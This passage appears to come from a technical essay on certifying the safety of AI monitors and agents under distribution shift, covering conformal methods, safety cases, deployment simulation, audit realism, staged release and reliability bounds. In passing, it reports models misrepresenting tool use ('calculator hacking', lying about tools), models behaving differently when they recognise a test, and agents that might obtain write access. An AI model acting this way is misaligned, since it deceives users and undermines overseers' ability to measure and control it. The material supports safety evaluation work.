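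Most of the paper concerns an easier setting, in which overlap holds and no weight exceeds a known cap. Liu and colleagues prove that even in this setting, no fixed amount of data is enough in every case if the company knows only the cap. The company can learn which kinds of input have become more common from unlabelled transcripts, and which kinds are risky from labelled chats. But if the kinds are so narrow that hardly any appears in both samples, it cannot tell whether the ones that have become more common are risky. The practical version of the procedure therefore assumes that the weight is constant within each of a few groups that the company chooses in advance.

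Liu and colleagues audited the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions in each. It issued certificates in 583 settings with exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights, and none of the certificates were false. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact certified in all 1,024 settings and violated its guarantee significantly more often than allowed in 662. In one setting, the procedure needed about 16,000 cases to certify every time with exact weights and about a million with estimated weights.

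Another experiment tested a real shift by calibrating question-answering systems on the SQuAD dataset and deploying them on news articles from NewsQA. The goal was to certify an error rate of at most 10% while answering at least 60% of questions. The procedure issued no certificate in any of the 1,000 trials for each of two language models. Labels for the news questions later suggested that this was correct, since at a 10% error rate Llama-3-8B could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. The simpler method certified Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of trials, although 28% of the model's answers were wrong.

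### Local weight variance

If the monitor passes a case to a person, it does not matter how large that case's weight is. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the unevenness of the weights only among the cases that the system answers:

(average of w² · S)/(average of w · S)²,

where S is 1 for answered cases and 0 for the others, and both averages are over P. Suppose the monitor for the programmers' chats answers only conversations, whose weight is 1/3. The ratio is then 0.1/0.09, or 1.11, and dividing 10,000 by it gives 9,000, exactly the number of labelled conversations. The global effective sample size (ESS) is only 2,000, because it includes the heavily weighted chats with code.

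In one family of 640 simulated settings, the number of labelled cases that the procedure needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with this local measure and 0.03 with global ESS. The evidence was weaker in a second family, where the correlation for the local measure was 0.50 and 162 of the 640 settings reached the maximum sample size before certifying. Still, the first result is a good reason to calculate ESS separately for the cases that the monitor will decide.

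### A claim that does not rest on sampling

Some safeguards limit harm on every input, so they work regardless of how often each input occurs. An agent with read-only access to a customer's files cannot delete them, whether or not its transcripts resemble the calibration data. Similarly, a robot arm with a weak motor can exert only a small force. For software, a mathematical proof can sometimes show that no sequence of commands bypasses a restriction.

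A quantilizer's construction limits how much more likely any action can become than under its base policy, but the base policy's harm rate still has to come from data or some other argument.

Such a claim depends on whether the real system matches the description. The access controls might contain a bug, or the agent might find a password that gives it write access. The claim also covers only the harms it names. Read-only access does not stop an agent from giving dangerous advice or leaking what it reads. The wording should include both limits: "The agent cannot change customers' files unless the access controls fail. This does not cover advice or leaks."

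Safeguards can greatly shrink a worst-case interval. In the earlier mixed deployment, 20% of transcripts were agent runs, the chats contributed 1.16 percentage points of risk, and the total could be as high as 21.16%. If the only harm that counts in an agent run is damage to files, and the company gives nine in ten runs read-only access, only 2% of transcripts are from runs that could damage files. The worst case then falls to 3.16%, without the company having to label any agent runs.

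### Recording the argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long required operators to write safety cases.

Suppose the company wants to claim that unflagged harm will occur in at most 2% of transcripts. Its scope is the mixed deployment above, with named versions of the agent and the monitor. A person reviews every run with write access before its changes take effect, and the company assumes that reviewers miss at most 10% of harmful runs. Even if all of those runs are harmful, they contribute at most 2% × 10% = 0.2%. Adding 1.16% for the chats gives 1.36%. (A real safety case would replace the 1.16% with an upper bound.)

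The argument combines sampling, abstention and a technical restriction, and the total is only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The safety case should therefore record what happens if each one fails completely while the others hold:

| Assumption | Worst-case risk if it fails |
|---|---|
| Each type of chat has the same miss rate as before | 80.2% |
| Read-only access prevents changes to files | 19.36% |
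| Reviewers miss at most 10% of harmful runs | 3.16% |

The scope should list the changes that would invalidate the argument, such as a new tool for the agent, a new version of the monitor, or a rise in the share of runs with write access.

The company should include failed diagnostics in the safety case too. Readers need to know if a classifier told chats from agent runs perfectly, or if the average raw weight was 0.001, even if the final argument does not use weighting. If the company tried four clipping limits and only two gave finite prediction sets, it should report all four. It should also record any refusal to certify and its cause. Liu and colleagues' procedure reports whether the data were insufficient to show that errors were rare enough or that the system would answer enough cases.

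People often quote a number without the paragraph around it, so each assumption should be as close as possible to the number it supports. These examples show how a misleading sentence could change:

| Faulty wording | Problem | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| "After correcting for the shift, we estimate a miss rate of 0.4% on agent runs." | Clipping made all the weights equal, so this is the rate for chats. | "We have no estimate for agent runs. A classifier could tell all of them from our labelled chats." |
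| "We found no evidence that the monitor is worse on agent runs." | Nobody labelled any. | "We have labelled no agent runs. The monitor flags 5% of them, so it could be missing harm in up to 95%." |
| "Our prediction sets have 90% coverage in deployment." | The sets for agent runs contain both labels. | "Average coverage is at least 90%. Agent runs, which are 20% of transcripts, all get both labels and go to a reviewer." |
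| "The agent did no harm in 10,000 tests, so its failure rate is below 0.03%." | The agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. | "With 95% confidence, the agent does harm in at most 0.03% of runs in our test environment. We do not know whether it behaves the same way for customers." |

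## Collecting evidence that overlaps with deployment

The company can restore a statistical claim about agent runs by labelling some of them. If people check 575 runs drawn at random and find no missed harm, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.52%, the same bound the company got from 10,000 chats with 40 misses. This method needs no weights and doesn't assume that runs resemble chats. But the runs exist only once the agent is in use, and the company wants to know the risk before then. It can try to imitate deployment in advance, or release the agent gradually and keep measuring.

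### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe its five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
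2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Have another model, with fixed instructions, grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

The simulation measures how the new model responds to each opening, so it doesn't matter that the old model responded differently. The mix of openings can still shift, for example if a better model attracts harder questions. But the openings should overlap well between successive versions of one chat product.

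The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as hate, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. They froze the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. The data excluded business customers, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with a file attached.

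### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the harmful-content categories. Over three releases, 13 of the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for 7. (Three of the six misses were for extremist content, where Challenging Prompts found no failures in any model and so predicted no change.)

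On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. A developer only learns after release which changes were large, so 12 out of 13 overstates how much the developer could have trusted a forecast before release.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some categories are about a hundred times as common as others in every release. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that the previous model's rates would stay the same.

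Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, but the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. It did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate tripled. The automated audit, however, would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This single success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence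 of how many rarer ones an audit would find.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because users' conversations changed or because the simulated environment differed from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversation openings from its own deployment. A difference between these results and the real rates points to the environment, while a difference from the original forecast points to the change in openings.

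Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since addressed this.

This is good news for OpenAI, because it can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. An overlap diagnostic that used a classifier to compare the two sets of openings could not have found the problem, because the difference arose later, in how the software and tools responded.

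Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to step-changes in what a model can do. A company moving from chats to agent runs is making such a change. It could give the new agent the opening messages from its old chats, but it would learn only how the agent behaves on requests that people used to make to a chatbot.

Sample size also limits the method. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

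### Awareness and simulated tools

Real openings contain few of the clues that reveal a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as evaluations. It mentioned an alignment evaluation in its private reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 27% of a set of tests for scheming.

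In the earlier model of evaluation awareness, these figures would make h and f almost equal, so recognition could add very little to the risk. But the figures are based only on the model's labels, not on how it ranks the transcripts, so they don't show that the two kinds of transcript are indistinguishable.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks that keep changing. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, which is how the safe-to-dangerous argument applies in practice. The researchers instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

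A second model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better model might still find differences. The method also has to start from past agent sessions, which a company releasing its first agent does not have.

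### Public chats as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot see OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and the study compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

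The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. When Williams and colleagues compared three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date.

The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, so the finding that these forecasts were worse is more reliable than the estimate of how much worse. A separate statistical comparison also found these categories significantly worse. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic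 work is much less common than in a dedicated coding tool, so the chats may be an even poorer guide to the company's agent.

### More realistic tests for agents

Without past sessions to replay, the company has to invent test tasks. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make invented tasks look more like real ones. They started with Petri, in which an auditor model makes up a scenario and plays the user and the tools.

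In the first technique, the auditor drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the most realistic. The second technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside the real software that coding agents use, such as Claude Code.

To measure realism, they showed the tested model one audit and one real transcript and asked it which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. The first technique raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit from 10% to 26%, but the rate rose only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

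Some of the remaining gap arises because most audits concern dramatic situations that are rare in ordinary work. So Ahlqvist and colleagues also had the auditor re-create 50 real coding sessions from their first messages, and compared each re-creation with the original. Even with the better of the two techniques, both Claude models could pick out the real session more than 80% of the time. Ignoring sampling error, this implies a TV of at least 0.37 between real and re-created sessions on the same task.

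Making the audits more realistic also made the auditor drift from the scenario it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Longer ordinary audits on a similar budget found more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. They are better for finding failures in models that rarely adjust their behaviour to tests. If the company suspects that its agent behaves differently when tested, realistic audits are better.

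Neither kind of audit estimates a failure rate in deployment. The researchers chose scenarios they found interesting, so the share of audits that go wrong may be very different from the share of customers' runs that will.

### Release in stages

Releasing the agent in stages replaces one large shift with several small ones. In the Gaussian example, a single step of D = 6 leaves practically no effective sample, while each of six steps of D = 1 leaves 37%. At that rate, 1,000 labelled cases from one stage give an effective sample size of about 370 at the next. The cases at each stage are also real and have real outcomes, unlike the artificial intermediate cases in a chain of density-ratio classifiers.

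Deploying in stages also helps when a new kind of case doesn't overlap with the old ones. Suppose the company first lets agent runs make up 1% of the monitor's transcripts. However bad the monitor is on them, they add at most one percentage point to the overall risk. If people then label 300 of these runs and find no misses, the miss rate on such runs is at most 1% with 95% confidence. If their share then rose to 20%, they would add at most 0.2 points to the overall risk, provided the later runs are of the same kind.

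If the bound at each of six stages has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. To have 95% confidence that all six bounds hold, the company can replace 3/n with 4.8/n, a modest increase.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-authorised pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. The last column shows what the rule of three would give if reviewers found no errors.

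| Stage | Patients | Review | 95% upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Depends on the number reviewed |

(Accounts differ on timing. ABC News gives at least weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly sample in the third, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives daily reviews and a weekly sample.)

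In the first stage, patients receive only prescriptions that physicians have approved. If none of the 100 patients comes to harm, the 3% bound applies only to the system and the physicians together, but the next stage relies on the system alone. The physicians' verdicts on the system's drafts remain valid in the next stage, because the system drafts the same prescription whether or not somebody checks it. If the physicians reject none of the 100 drafts, the system's rate of unacceptable drafts is at most 3%.

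The second stage gives the first evidence about prescriptions that nobody checked beforehand. If its limit of 500 patients includes the original 100, only 400 receive such prescriptions, and the bound is 0.75%.

Evidence accumulates more slowly in the third stage because the system has to issue 5,000 prescriptions before random review covers another 500. A bad prescription that causes no reported side effect has a 90% chance of not being reviewed.

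According to the company, moving the pilot to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 10%.

The pilot's narrow scope helps preserve overlap. It covers adults without severe acne, and the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and does not cover services outside the approved proposal, which the parties can amend only in writing. A good record with topical treatments would not automatically allow the company to extend the service to pills, and it would provide no statistical evidence about them.

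In an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they find no errors in a class, the upper bound on its error rate is 1.2%, calculated without data from other classes.

### Monitoring risk after release

Once the agent is in use, the company can label a random sample of runs and track the miss rate. If it repeats an ordinary test whenever new labels arrive, the chance of a false alarm grows. For a standard two-sided test, that chance rises from 5% with one check to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks. A sequential test stays valid however often the company checks.

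Suppose the company tolerates a miss rate of 1% and wants to detect a rise to 5%. It starts with a score of 1. Each miss multiplies the score by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each labelled run without a miss multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The company raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. As long as the miss rate is 1% or less, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) develops more general tests of this kind, which respond to a rise in risk and ignore harmless shifts.

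If the miss rate rises to 5%, the alarm comes after 73 to 112 labelled runs on average. By then the labelled sample contains about four to six misses. If the company labels one run in ten, the monitor will have missed about ten times as many altogether.

The sample also has to include runs the monitor did not flag. If people label only flagged runs, they will never find a miss, and the score will keep falling even while the monitor is failing.

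### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use incoming labels to adjust prediction sets. Let α be the error rate the company wants, and let αₜ be the rate the method aims for on case t. After each case, it updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, an error lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next set more cautious. A correct set raises it by 0.001.

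The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T cases, the total change in αₜ is γ times the difference between αT and the number of errors. But αₜ can never stray far. Once it drops below 0, the set contains every label, so no error can occur and αₜ rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the set is empty and the resulting error brings it down. The average error rate therefore differs from α by at most

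(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

If α₁ is also 10%, this is 91/T, or 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the result holds even if deployment suddenly switches from chats to agent runs.

It is still a weak form of safety. Suppose that happens, and that the true label of every run has a higher score than any calibration chat. The first 12 sets are all wrong, which pushes αₜ below 0. The next nine contain both labels, so they are right but useless. Then αₜ becomes positive again, and the method produces another informative set, which is also wrong. This cycle of nine useless sets and one wrong one repeats indefinitely, so coverage settles at exactly 90% even though every informative set is wrong.

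The method also needs each case's label before the next case arrives. If labels take a week and the agent completes 1,000 runs a week, it will complete 1,000 runs before the first correction.

Even with instant labels, a guarantee on the average error rate does not prevent a single catastrophic error. If the agent deletes a customer's only copy of its records, the method makes later sets more cautious, which brings the error rate back to its target but does not recover the records.

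### Testing with a different mix of cases

Safety engineers faced many of these problems long before language models. For example, a system is often tested on a different mix of situations from the one it encounters in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) derive confidence bounds for this case in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand for systems with different operational and test profiles*.

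When there are no failures, a short argument gives a bound. Suppose the company runs nᵢ tests of type i, that type makes up a share sᵢ of operation, and its unknown failure rate is rᵢ. The chance of seeing no failures at all is at most exp(−Σ nᵢrᵢ). This is below 5% unless Σ nᵢrᵢ is at most 3, so with 95% confidence

overall risk = Σ sᵢrᵢ ≤ 3 × (the largest value of sᵢ/nᵢ).

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 test runs had read-only access to files and 1,000 had write access, all without failures. If the two types are equally common in operation, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 0.5/1,000 = 0.15%. Splitting the 10,000 runs evenly, again without failures, would have lowered it to 0.03%. If the company does not know the future mix, the even split still gives a bound of 0.06% for any mix of these two types.

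If the company hasn't tested a type of case, it has to add that type's whole share of deployment to the bound, as in a worst-case interval. It can choose a mix of tests to suit an uncertain future, but the mix can only include types of case it has thought of.

### Failure rates too low to test

For the worst failures, even the right mix of tests cannot provide enough evidence. Civil aviation has long used a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

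Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a year without failing should give only about even odds that it will run another year without failing. If the developer of an AI agent updates the model every few months, that year may not count in full, because the old record supports the new version only if the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

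If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful runs and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.01%, but Butler and Finelli argue that tests cannot confirm independence at such low rates. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two monitors built on similar language models could easily miss the same harmful runs. To show directly that the pair misses at most 0.01% of harmful runs, the company would need about 30,000 harmful runs, each caught by at least one monitor.
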